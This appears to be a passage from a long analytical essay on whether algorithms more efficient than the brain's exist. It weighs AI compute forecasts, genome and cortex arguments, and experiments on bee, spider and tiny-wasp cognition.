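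Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about Cotra's report. Knowledge of how to build minds accumulates, so he expects an estimate based on today's most efficient known method to be too high, rather than equally likely to be too high or too low. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two or three years, but Yudkowsky thinks this badly understates the effect of new ideas. By his estimate, the assumption implies that people could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, using the techniques of 2006 and only 8 to 16 times as much computing power. Nobody has run that test, and he expected Cotra's colleagues to deny that their model implied it.

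The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Biological Anchors*, gives Cotra's forecast as a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2052. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he finds that her assumptions mostly held up better than those of her challengers, particularly her view that larger models would be more capable. But he no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible, and most current estimates he cites are earlier. Yudkowsky had expected the forecast to be too late. A forecast can be too late because people spend more on computers than expected or because they find better algorithms, so this error is weak evidence that shortcuts exist.

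### Seven multipliers

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, attempt a more detailed estimate of how far human learning falls short of the best possible. They need this to estimate how far AI could improve through software alone once it can do all of AI research. They start from the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime and list seven ways to learn more efficiently, three through better data and four through a better algorithm.

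| Source of the gain | Multiplier | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| More data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Higher-quality data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| **All data factors** | **90 to 300 million** | **about 2 to 8.5** |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
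| Improvements that blind search missed | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination between minds | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| **All algorithm factors** | **81 to 300,000** | **about 2 to 5.5** |
| **Everything** | **about 7,000 to 90 trillion** | **about 4 to 14** |

The largest multiplier comes from a 2022 DeepMind study known as the Chinchilla paper, which found that a language model performs best for a given amount of computation when it trains on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter (a number adjusted in training). Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses as its parameters and count one piece of data for every second of a 30-year education, or about 10⁹. By that count the brain has 100,000 synapses per piece of data, while the Chinchilla rule is 20 pieces of data per synapse. If the rule applied to brains, a smaller network with more experience could perform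 as well with 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation. They warn that the rule may not apply, but find it very plausible that animals die too young to make full use of their brains.

The other two data factors are study time and the quality of teaching materials. Someone training to be an AI researcher spends at most eight hours a day on it and the rest on sleep, friends and other interests, while a machine could study all day. Its teaching materials could also be much better. People learn faster from an outstanding teacher, and a machine could learn from demonstrations that no human could give.

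Better data can make a brain more capable without changing its algorithm, as when a child goes to a better school, so the resulting gains are not shortcuts. No animal could have evolved a superhuman teacher, so the absence of small-brained thinkers has no bearing on these gains either.

That leaves the four algorithm factors. The first covers things neurons cannot do well or at all. Signals travel slowly across the brain, and synapses change only in response to what happens nearby, whereas software can reuse the same parameters throughout a network and adjust all of them together. But Davidson and Houlden note that computers have constraints too, particularly on memory access, and that evolution could shape the brain's hardware and software together.

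The factor for human variation is based on an imagined person with all the best mutations that now occur separately, plus further changes of the same kind. The paper's estimate is that these might add more than 100 IQ points. By its rough conversion, doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning adds about 30 points, so 100 points would correspond to about ten times the computation.

Their example of blind search is a nerve in the giraffe that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it began. This shows that evolution can get stuck with a silly design, but a few metres of wasted nerve probably does a giraffe very little harm, so it doesn't show that evolution would preserve a brain that used 30 times as much computation as it needed. They add that the brain's learning algorithm has to fit in the genome, while engineers could write a vastly longer one or build knowledge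 in directly.

The coordination factor applies to groups. People have to put their thoughts into words, while copies of an AI could pass their internal states to one another directly. This could make a team much more capable, but it would not make any one mind more efficient, so it is not a shortcut in the sense used here.

Multiplying all seven factors gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden consider 14 extremely high and suspect that they have counted some gains twice, so they lower the top of the range to 10. This cut is a judgement, and they don't say which factors overlap. Forethought's estimate for all software progress uses the reduced range. Without the data factors, the range is about 2 to 5.5, and without coordination as well, it is about 1.5 to 4.5.

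The small-brain argument applies to even less of the estimate. It has no bearing on methods that neurons cannot run, so it doesn't affect the gains from escaping physical constraints. It applies only to the gains from human variation and blind search, which together come to a factor of between 9 and 300. Accepting the argument completely would therefore lower the estimate by at most two and a half orders of magnitude.

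Davidson and Houlden say the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork, and they single it out when they warn that their model's results are only as good as its inputs. They also give a reason for doubt. The research group Epoch found that the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2 improved a hundredfold in three years, but found no examples of much larger gains over any period.

The paper's method also assumes part of the answer. Each of the seven multipliers is at least three, so even the most pessimistic combination shows a large gain. Someone who thought evolution had found the best algorithm that neurons can run would set the lower limit for blind search at one, and nothing in the paper would prove them wrong. The estimate shows how large the gains would be if the authors' hunches are right, but it isn't independent evidence that the gains exist.

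### More from a large brain, or the same from a small one

Davidson and Houlden mean upward gains. They think downward gains could have much lower limits, since nobody could train an AGI with only the computation GPT-4 uses to produce one token.

Cutting the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime by ten orders of magnitude leaves 10¹⁴, which a brain performs in a tenth of a second. It is hard to believe that any algorithm could learn everything an adult knows with so little computation. Cutting the lifetime total by 5.5 orders of magnitude, the top of the algorithm range, would leave a little under an hour of brain activity. Cutting it by two would leave about four months, which seems like it could be enough.

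The factor for undertraining looks even stranger when it is used to estimate how small a network could match a human brain. Training a network takes roughly six operations per parameter for each piece of data. If the Chinchilla rule held for brains and saved 4.5 orders of magnitude of training compute, the equivalent network would have about 400 million parameters and eight lifetimes of experience. With as many synapses per neuron as a human brain has, that is about 350,000 neurons, roughly a third as many as a honeybee has. But in 2019 researchers were training language models with about that many parameters on billions of words, and those models did not think like people. A word is not the same as a second of human experience, so this is not a clean test, but it is a good reason not to use the rule to infer that such a small network could match a brain.

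An algorithm that works better at larger scales, like Strassen's, gives a larger upward gain than downward gain. Suppose, for illustration, that a new algorithm multiplies the value of each neuron by the square root of the number of neurons in billions. In a human brain, with 86 billion neurons, each would be worth about nine ordinary neurons. But a brain using this algorithm would still need about 20 billion neurons to match an ordinary human brain, because the multiplier shrinks along with the brain. The upward gain is ninefold, while the downward gain is a little over fourfold, too small to count as a shortcut. In a honeybee, the new algorithm would make each neuron about 30 times less useful, so selection would favor the existing one.

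Insects could never have revealed an algorithm like that. We would have to look at animals with brains about as large as ours and see whether any of them got far more out of the same amount of tissue. Only a few lineages have ever had brains that large, so evolution has had very few chances to produce large gains.

### Ramanujan and von Neumann

Another commenter on *Brain Efficiency* thinks that people have already run algorithms that evolution has not found. Srinivasa Ramanujan, a largely self-taught Indian mathematician, produced thousands of results, many without proofs, before he died in 1920 at 32. He and von Neumann had ordinary human brains, as far as anyone knows. The commenter thinks they almost certainly ran a better algorithm on this hardware, and suggests that Ramanujan may even have used less computation than other people.

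One reply is that evolution also produced Ramanujan and von Neumann. The commenter anticipated this and argued that the hardware evolution supplied should not get the credit for their achievements. Whether that argument works depends on where their advantage came from. If it came mainly from their genes, then evolution had found the better design, and the question is why it stayed rare. Its rarity would lower the chance that selection keeps a better algorithm, and so lower q, but it would not show that evolution fails to find better algorithms.

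If the advantage came mainly from methods they worked out for themselves, lifetime learning found something that evolution had not. That certainly happens, since no gene contains the rules of algebra. But it happened in a brain of the usual size, running the usual learning algorithm, and people can often teach such methods to each other. A smaller brain might not have been able to learn them.

In either case, these were biological brains, so by definition whatever they ran is not a shortcut. Their examples also concern greater ability from a human-sized brain, and the gains may be modest. On Davidson and Houlden's conversion, being 60 IQ points above average is equivalent to having four times the usual computation. IQ may be a poor measure of what set Ramanujan apart, and the conversion is very rough. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would measure how much more a brain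 of 86 billion neurons can do in mathematics, and nobody has reported similar ability in a brain the size of a dog's.

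## The case that evolution found a simple algorithm that needs a large brain

Some researchers accept that no small-brained animal thinks like a person, but they think evolution found a good general learning algorithm long ago. They think the algorithm takes few instructions to specify but needs many neurons and years of experience to produce human-level thought. On this view, a mouse has the algorithm but too few neurons and too little experience. The evidence comes from the size of the genome, the structure of the cortex and the short time since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

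### A genome too small to list the brain's connections

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calculates how much information it would take to list every connection in the brain. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so listing 10¹⁴ connections takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, which makes it about 600,000 times too small to hold the list, even if all of it were devoted to the brain.

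The size of the gap depends on what the list includes. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, Nielsen describes each connection with ten numbers and gets 7 × 10¹⁶ bits, about 12 million times what the genome can hold. Even one bit per synapse would be far too much for the genome to hold, so the genes must specify rules for growing connections. Such rules can be very short. For example, a rule that connects every neuron to its four nearest neighbours would wire a grid of any size.

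So the starting design is short compared with the finished brain, but it could still be long for a program. A thousand lines of code might take 300,000 bits, and the genome could hold about 20,000 programs of that length. Zador notes that one species of lungfish has 40 times as much DNA as a human, so evolution could also have made the genome longer. The length of the genome also doesn't limit how much computation the resulting brain has to do.

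### A repeated circuit in the cortex

One way to build a large brain from a short description is to copy the same part many times. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) attributes this idea mainly to the neuroscientists Vernon Mountcastle, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel. They proposed that the neocortex consists of repeated columns of cells, which have the same basic wiring and do much the same thing to whatever signals they receive. The genes would then need to describe only one column, and evolution could enlarge the brain by adding more. Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot and now studies the cortex, thinks human brains grew this way, and that they grew too fast for evolution to have made deep changes to the circuit.

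Nielsen describes an experiment on newborn ferrets that supports the idea. In 2000, a team led by Mriganka Sur reported that it had redirected signals from the animals' eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound. The auditory cortex then developed groups of cells tuned to different orientations, arranged in a messier version of the map found in the visual cortex. The ferrets could also learn to respond differently to lights from different directions. This suggests that at least two parts of the cortex can learn in similar ways, although the tests measured only crude vision.

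*Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014) gives reasons not to extend this result to the whole cortex. The experiments used only the areas that first receive signals from the senses, which might share a method for recognising patterns that other areas lack. The rewired area also kept some of its original properties. More than a decade later, nobody appeared to have published a successful attempt to send visual signals to a very different area, such as the prefrontal cortex. This gap is serious because people rely on the prefrontal cortex for planning and reasoning, the abilities most relevant here.

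Researchers still disagree about how uniform the cortex is. *Relaxing the Constraints on Predictive Coding Models* (2020) finds some evidence that it is surprisingly uniform, but calls the claim controversial and lists the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel among its critics. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes the cortex as a family of related designs that differ by region, so that an area is suited to some kinds of learning before it has any experience. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky went further, arguing that intelligence comes from a great diversity of mechanisms with no single principle behind them. Nielsen was not convinced, because different regions could still follow from common principles, just as comets and planets move differently under the same law of gravity.

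Regional differences would make the algorithm longer, but perhaps not by much. If the regions differ mainly in a few settings, such as how many cells each layer has, the genome has plenty of room to specify them. The ferret experiments would be weak evidence about human reasoning, though, if the frontal areas learn differently.

### The short time since chimpanzees

Zador says the basic organisation of the neocortex already existed when the first placental mammals appeared, about 100 million years ago. Nielsen puts the split between the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees at about 5 million years ago. On these figures, about 95 per cent of the time since the first placental mammals passed before that split.

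Nielsen also estimates how much new design the human brain could contain. He counts about 125 million letters that differ between the human and chimpanzee genomes, or 250 million bits. If half of that concerns the brain, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the brain's share is 125 million bits, about as much information as 25 million words of English or 30 copies of the King James Bible. This could be a huge overestimate, because much of the difference may be fine-tuning. Even so, he guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in that difference rather than in what we share with chimpanzees.

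Zador, by contrast, sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks, and he thinks the step from mouse to human intelligence may be fairly small. Byrnes, the AI-safety researcher who compared the genome to a programmer's code, agrees that little changed. He adds that people with essentially the same brain design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which has an obvious connection to life on the African savannah. A commenter replied that farming does have such a connection, since hunter-gatherers had long burned land to attract game and encouraged the plants they ate. Building rockets is a better example of an ability that evolution could not have selected for directly.

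Evolution has had little time to add to the algorithm since the human lineage split off, so a completely new human algorithm is unlikely. But it could still have made an important improvement to the old one, because a small change to an algorithm can have a large effect.

If chimpanzees already have a suitable algorithm, something else must explain why they do not do science. Byrnes lists several possible reasons in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. An animal with the right algorithm could still learn nothing like mathematics, because what the algorithm achieves also depends on brain size, on what the animal finds rewarding and on its surroundings, including a culture full of ideas to learn from.

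### How little hardware Byrnes thinks is enough

Byrnes gave his fullest version of this position in 2025. He thinks the whole cortex is more or less one algorithm that learns from scratch, and that this algorithm is the main source of human intelligence. He describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Nobody knows how these units work. He says the dozens of existing theories contradict each other, and that simulations based on them do nothing useful.

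So Byrnes's evidence that the algorithm is simple comes from the brain's anatomy and history, not from a working version of it. One commenter objected that he was citing brains as proof of something simpler than today's language models, when brains are messier. Another suspected that the cortex does roughly what language models already do, and that the missing part lies in older regions beneath it. When critics ask why nobody has found such a powerful algorithm yet, Byrnes answers that many mathematical proofs are elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to find.

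Byrnes had estimated the necessary hardware earlier, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He gave a 75 per cent chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AI as capable as John von Neumann at human speed, once engineers had spent a few years making the software efficient. The card performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. The median forecast on the website Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷, thousands of times as much, for a test that he considers much easier.

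Byrnes uses Carlsmith's method of counting signals at synapses, but with low values throughout. He assumes at most 10¹⁴ signals a second and one FLOP per signal. He then suggests that the real requirement may be about 100 times lower, because translation could reduce the computation needed, as in his 30-neuron example. He acknowledges that he gives no justification for the factor of 100.

He illustrates the principle with old video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. In 2011, a programmer trying to imitate it perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, which was a thousand times faster. Looser imitations had run well on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s. But one FLOP per signal already leaves out nearly everything a real synapse does, so it is not clear that a looser imitation of the brain could reduce the computation by another factor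 of 100.

A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that graphics cards and brains work too differently for Byrnes's comparison. Only a small fraction of synapses are active at any moment, whereas a graphics card is fastest when it does the same operation on large blocks of numbers. The card can read about 10¹² bytes a second from its memory. If each of 10¹⁴ signals a second needed its own one-byte value from that memory, the card would be about 100 times too slow. Byrnes's estimate would then need his unexplained factor of 100 to cover that shortfall, leaving no safety margin.

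Memory could be an even bigger problem. Byrnes thinks a brain has learned at most about 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit on the card. A commenter on his later essay assumed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, which comes to 100 terabytes, or 8,000 times as much.

In 2025, Byrnes added that one such card might also be enough to train the AI from scratch. Training would take about 380 years at Cotra's figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime, or 38 years at Byrnes's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the brain. With the further factor of 100 on top of that, it would take less than five months.

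None of this requires a shortcut as defined here. Byrnes's low figures come from a low estimate of what the brain computes and from a saving in translation. He thinks leaving out functions an AI doesn't need, such as smell, would save perhaps a factor of two. When someone proposes a better design for intelligence, he usually finds that the brain already uses it or has a better one. So human-level AI could run on a gaming computer even if evolution found the best algorithm there is, as the small-brain argument concludes.

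### Innate skills in a small genome

Zador agrees with Byrnes that a compact set of genetic rules builds the brain, but disagrees about what the rules contain. He argues that most animal behaviour is innate and does not come from a clever learning algorithm. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a spider is ready to hunt as soon as it hatches. Related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

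Innate skills can give a species an evolutionary advantage. Zador imagines one species born with 98 per cent of its adult ability and another born with 50 per cent that needs a month to learn the rest. If their adult abilities are equal, the first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive and they breed sooner. Evolution favours learning when the environment changes too quickly for innate behaviour to keep up, or when learning leads to greater adult ability.

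These skills have to pass through what Zador calls the genomic bottleneck, the small amount of information that genes can carry from one generation to the next. He and his colleagues tested whether artificial networks could pass on skills this way in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024). They used a small network as the genome and a large one as the brain, and gave each neuron in the large network a binary label. The small network took the labels of two neurons and calculated the strength of the connection between them. By doing this for every pair, it could generate the whole large network.

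The researchers first trained the large network briefly on a task, then trained the small one to reproduce the large one's connections. They rebuilt the large network from the result and started again, repeating this 500 times for handwritten digits. They wanted a large network that would perform well before any training of its own.

| Task | Connections and other values in the large network | Compression | Score when built | Score after ordinary training |
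|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,000 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,000 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour pictures of ten kinds of object | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing scores 10 per cent on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections for the digit task, the score fell to that level, so the skill came from how the connections were arranged. In the video game BeamRider, the network played almost perfectly from the start even after about 3,500-fold compression. In a harder task, running with a simulated cheetah's body, the researchers highlighted a network compressed only 4.9-fold, although performance declined modestly with further compression.

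The results give less support to the idea that a small genome produces a better learner. On the colour pictures, the compressed networks started with a higher score but improved at the same rate as ordinary ones. A network built for digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one starting from scratch. A network built for the colour pictures learned house numbers much faster, but ordinary pre-training helped just as much. Compression helped more than ordinary pre-training when the researchers transferred only the earliest layers, which detect simple features. With the first layer alone, the network reached 50 per cent accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data instead of 4.8.

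So we cannot tell from the genome arithmetic whether the genes mostly describe a general learner or a large collection of innate skills, because skills can also be compressed. The experiment does not show that a genome could hold all of a person's abilities. It also does not show that natural selection could find such a compact code, because Shuvaev and colleagues trained both networks with gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust every connection to reduce errors. They also fed what the large network had learned back into the small one, whereas animals do not write what they learn into their genes.

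Byrnes can accept most of Zador's examples. He divides the brain into a cortex that learns and older parts that supply drives and instincts, and he does not expect an AI to need a human's instinctive reaction to spiders. Faces are harder for him to explain. Babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, monkeys raised without seeing faces still prefer them at first sight, and a particular area of the cortex specialises in them. Zador thinks innate circuits provide a framework and experience fills in the individual faces.

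If human reasoning also depends on many such frameworks, a machine that starts from nothing may need more experience than a child does. Zador concludes that what people call general intelligence is so closely fitted to human abilities that only a machine built like a brain could match it. That would leave little room for shortcuts. But tasks like proving theorems are less closely fitted to human abilities, since anyone can check the answer, whatever method produced it.

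### Hanson's large set of tools

The economist Robin Hanson suggests that the brain could be general without having a general algorithm. He compares it to the metabolism of a single-celled organism, which makes many more enzymes than it needs in its current surroundings. The spare enzymes take a lot of resources to make, but they allow new chemical pathways to evolve through small random changes. He also describes an experiment with simple electronic circuits in which four logic gates were enough for the task, but new functions evolved easily only when there were sixteen.

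A brain could similarly contain many specialised tools that it can connect in many ways. Evolution, learning and culture would all search for useful combinations. Hanson points out that people use less of their brain for a task as they get better at it, and that losing half the brain doesn't always greatly reduce a person's abilities. He thinks humans may have crossed a threshold once they had enough tools, or good enough ones, to copy each other's behaviour reliably.

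On this view, intelligence also needs a large brain, but for the opposite reason to Byrnes's. The brain has to hold many different tools that no single short program could replace. Hanson thinks engineers might be able to remove 50 to 90 per cent of the brain from a computer simulation of a person who did only one job. That would make the simulated brain two to ten times smaller, but it would no longer be generally intelligent. The circuits suggest a more relevant reduction, because a designer who did not need to leave room for evolution could use four gates instead of sixteen. A fourfold reduction in the brain would still be too small to count as a shortcut.

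Hanson argues by analogy rather than from direct evidence about brains. A brain that recovers well from damage could equally be running one flexible algorithm throughout. If he is right, a sudden discovery is less likely, because engineers would have to collect tools gradually.

### Neuron counts and large dinosaurs

Herculano-Houzel has counted the neurons in many animals' brains and concluded that the human brain is an enlarged primate brain with no extraordinary features. A primate brain has more neurons than most other mammals' brains of the same size, because primate neurons stay small even in species with larger brains. She thinks the other great apes are the exception, because their brains are small for primates of their body size.

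Elephants are hard to explain if intelligence depends on brain size, because they have had very large brains for about 20 million years, around a hundred times as long as modern humans have existed. The number of cortical neurons may matter more than size, since humans have about three times as many as elephants. But the pilot whale that Cannell cites has nearly twice as many cortical neurons as a human, so it fits this explanation less well.

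In an online discussion of these findings, a critic argued that counting neurons cannot show whether the algorithm changed. Herculano-Houzel's method dissolves brain tissue to count the cell nuclei, and dissolving the tissue destroys the wiring. Two brains with equal numbers of neurons would give the same result even if one ran a much better algorithm.

The critic thought large dinosaurs provided a better test. Their bodies could have carried and fed large brains, and they had more than 150 million years to evolve them. If extra neurons had made them much cleverer, selection should have kept adding neurons, as it did in human ancestors. It did not, so the critic concluded that the algorithm in dinosaur brains gained little from more neurons.

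A supporter of Hawkins wondered, not entirely seriously, whether some dinosaurs had been clever. Crows are living dinosaurs, and some of them, with brains of around 16 grams, solve problems about as well as chimpanzees. The supporter gave *Tyrannosaurus rex* a brain of about a kilogram, but that weight is doubtful because a reptile's brain often fills only part of its skull. The evidence from crows is also inconclusive, since birds could have improved the algorithm after they separated from other dinosaurs.

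Dinosaurs might also have had little use for greater intelligence. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the researcher Carl Shulman notes that IQ predicts success much better in some jobs than in others, with correlations of 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors and about 0.2 for simple manual work. He suggests that the correlation could be as low as 0.1 for elephants and orcas. An animal without hands could have an algorithm that improved greatly with size and still benefit too little from a larger brain for natural selection to favor one. The dinosaurs' failure is therefore only weak evidence about their algorithm.

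If Herculano-Houzel is right, mammals have kept much the same algorithm for about 100 million years. That could mean nothing better was available, but it would also mean that mammals hardly searched beyond one basic circuit, which lowers q for any shortcut that needs a different circuit. If her critic is right, evolution improved the algorithm somewhere between the early dinosaurs and humans. The improvement made extra neurons more useful, so it was an upward gain. If it came in the last few million years, evolution was still finding better algorithms very recently, which makes it less likely that it had already found the best one.

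## What animals with small brains can do

Animals with tiny brains have passed tests that psychologists first used on pigeons, monkeys and apes. No insect, spider or bird has near-human intelligence, so the third premise of the small-brain argument holds in its simplest form. But the tests might also show how much ability different animals get from each neuron. If a bee does with a million neurons what a monkey does with several billion, the bee may have a much better algorithm. Or the task may not need many neurons, and the monkey may use the rest of its brain for other things.

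### Same and different in honeybees

*Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) reviews two decades of attempts to teach bees the relations "same" and "different". A honeybee's brain fills about a cubic millimetre and has fewer than a million neurons. In the first experiment, which Giurfa and his colleagues published in 2001, each bee passed a sample, such as a blue disc, at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze and then chose between a blue arm and a yellow one. Only the arm that matched the sample held sugar water. The researchers varied both the sample and the rewarded side, so a bee could not succeed by always choosing blue or always turning left.

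The researchers then replaced the colours with black-and-white stripes, which were new to these bees, and the bees still chose the matching arm. Bees trained on stripes could also match colours, and bees also transferred the rule between smells and colours. Other bees learned to choose the arm that differed from the sample. In a later experiment, bees matched groups of two or three items by number, whatever the items looked like, but could not do so reliably with four.

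Some critics attribute this to flower constancy, the habit of returning to one kind of flower for as long as it provides food. Giurfa replies that this habit depends on finding food at the flower, but the sample in the maze never had any. Flower constancy also cannot explain how bees learned to pick the arm that differed.

In *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network inspired by the insect brain*, Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues (2018) offer a simpler explanation that does fit. They modelled the mushroom bodies, a part of the insect brain that links sights and smells to rewards. In real bees, cells there respond up to 50 per cent less when the same thing appears again within a few minutes. In the model, a second group of cells adds up this activity and fires only if the total is high, which happens for something new but not for a repeat. The bee then only has to learn whether to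 approach or avoid whatever sets off this signal. A bee that learns to avoid new things will appear to choose by sameness, and the rule will work for stripes as well as colours because the signal doesn't depend on what the object is.

The model also matched how slowly the bees learned. They needed about 60 trials, against three to link a colour or smell with food, and were then right only about 75 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Giurfa also cites a model of the mushroom bodies, but he treats it as a clue to how bees form a concept rather than as a reason to deny that they have one. Whether this counts as a concept matters little to the question of shortcuts. If fading responses are enough to pass the test, passing it takes very few neurons, and the bee's success doesn't indicate an unusually good algorithm for thinking.

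*Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* notes that nobody had shown this kind of matching across the senses even in non-human primates. That is a good reason to doubt that the test measures general intelligence, since it would rank bees above monkeys. Bees can also make a task easier by the way they move. *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task Into a Simple Discrimination Task* describes bees that inspected the parts of a pattern one after another in a fixed flight path, which let them solve what looked like a problem about spatial relations by recognising one part.

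In a harder version of the test, an animal must match a pair of identical objects with another identical pair. Every object is new, so familiarity can't help. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows could do this, but crows have over a thousand times as many neurons as bees.

### Puzzle boxes and balls

Bumblebees also have about a million neurons. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) tested them with a box that held sugar water under a clear lid. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, before it could push a red tab that turned the lid. Some bees had worked out how to open a one-step box alone in an earlier study, *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2023). The two-step box was meant to be too hard for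 a bee to solve alone.

As a control, the researchers gave three colonies closed boxes for a total of 36 to 72 hours, without a trained bee to watch, and no bee opened one. Training each demonstrator took about two days and worked only after the researchers put a temporary reward under the blue tab. They then paired 15 untrained bees with demonstrators for up to 13 hours. Five learned to open the box without ever getting a reward for the first step, although only two opened ten or more boxes when tested alone.

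The primatologist Kathelijne Koops told Scientific American that this study and a similar one on chimpanzees were convincing evidence that animals can teach each other things too complex to invent alone. Elisa Bandini of the University of Zurich was less sure, objecting in Kowatek's *Bumblebees show each other how to solve complex puzzles* that the untaught bees never got the extra reward the demonstrators had needed, and might have solved the box alone with it.

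Another simple explanation may be that the successful bees copied one continuous movement that ended in sugar, without understanding that the first step made the second possible. Some demonstrators pushed the two tabs separately, while others squeezed through in one unbroken movement that shifted both. All five bees that learned had watched a squeezing demonstrator, and none of the five that watched the separate pushes learned. With so few bees, the difference could also be luck.

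A study in *Science* in June 2026 tested whether bumblebees could solve a problem without being shown how. Akshaye Bhambore and colleagues taught bees that a blue artificial flower held sugar and that a foam ball would move. They then put the flower on a ceiling that was too low for the bees to drink in flight but too high for them to reach from the floor. To get the sugar, a bee had to roll the ball under the flower and climb on it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly*, nearly 75 per cent of the bees that had learned about both objects succeeded, and so did 16 of 22 when a wall hid the flower.

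The University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* says the team tried to rule out explanations including accident, play, trial and error, and steering towards a visible target. It also says nobody had trained the bees to roll the ball. But *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), the team's own description of its data, lists a pre-training experience in which bees displaced the ball to reach a reward. A bee with that experience had already learned that moving the ball could lead to sugar. It still had to move the ball to the right place, and the tests with a hidden flower are the best evidence that bees remembered where that was.

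Olli Loukola, the study's senior author, told Scientific American (*Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*) that the number of neurons does not correlate with cognitive ability. One task is not enough evidence for such a broad claim. A chimpanzee can learn hundreds of things that nobody has seen a bee do, and Bhambore says the team has not yet tested whether bees understand which objects would work. Loukola says he is not claiming that bees think like people.

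### Detours in a jumping spider

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunts other spiders, often in their own webs. Nobody has counted its neurons, but estimates for much larger spiders are only in the tens of thousands (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020). Their paper, *Arthropod Intelligence?*, describes an experiment in which a *Portia* on a tower could see two boxes, one with lures made from dead spiders and the other with pieces of leaf. Water surrounded the apparatus, and the spider disliked getting wet. To reach the lures, it had to climb down, walk away from them, and find the start of the correct walkway.

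The researchers removed the lures and leaves once the spider had left the tower, so it could not check its goal on the way. They chose the side at random and tested each spider once, without training. Of 266 spiders, 251 (94 per cent) chose the correct path. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* describes a delayed detour test in which octopuses, which have around 500 million neurons, succeeded in about three trials out of four. The apparatus and rewards differed between the two tests, so comparing the percentages does not show which animal is better at detours.

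A spider may not need to remember the whole route. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports similar results for 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders, which seemed intent on the start of the correct path on their way down. A spider could find that place by moving its gaze along the walkway from the prey to the near end, and would then have to remember only one location. This is still a kind of planning, because the spider sets a goal before it can act on it, but it needs much less memory and computation than comparing whole routes.

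The simplest account of an animal's behaviour isn't obviously the right default. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that the null hypothesis should draw on what else is known about the animal. *Portia* hunts dangerous prey that behaves in many different ways, and jumping spiders have unusually large learning centres for spiders, so there is some reason to expect complex abilities. Even so, Cross and colleagues consider the spider's skill innate, since it needed no practice. If so, natural selection had millions of years to fit a method to this one problem. *Portia* would then show how little brain a specialised skill can need, but general intelligence also has to handle problems that an animal's ancestors never met.

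### The smallest brains and what extra neurons buy

The parasitic wasp *Megaphragma* is smaller than some single-celled organisms. In 2012 the entomologist Alexey Polilov estimated that one species had about 7,400 neurons in its whole nervous system. *Structure of the Brain of the Smallest Coleoptera* explains that up to 97 per cent of the wasp's neurons lose their nuclei late in development, which saves space but leaves the wiring intact. The smallest known beetle's brain has nearly the same volume as the wasp's and contains about 9,500 cells, which seem to keep their nuclei.

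Polilov (2017), in *Anatomy of adult Megaphragma*, found that the wasp's body remains surprisingly complex. The wasp flies and lays its eggs inside the eggs of other insects, but these observations are not controlled tests of reasoning. The simplest explanation is that its genes specify nearly all of this behaviour. It lives only a few days as an adult, so it has little time to benefit from learning.

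*The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains* (Raji and Potter, 2021) reports a count of about 199,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain, many times as many as the wasp *Megaphragma* has. Both insects fly, feed and find places to lay their eggs, but some of the fly's extra neurons give it better eyesight. The wasp's eye has about 29 lenses and the fly's has about 750, and behind each lens is a similar small circuit that processes visual signals.

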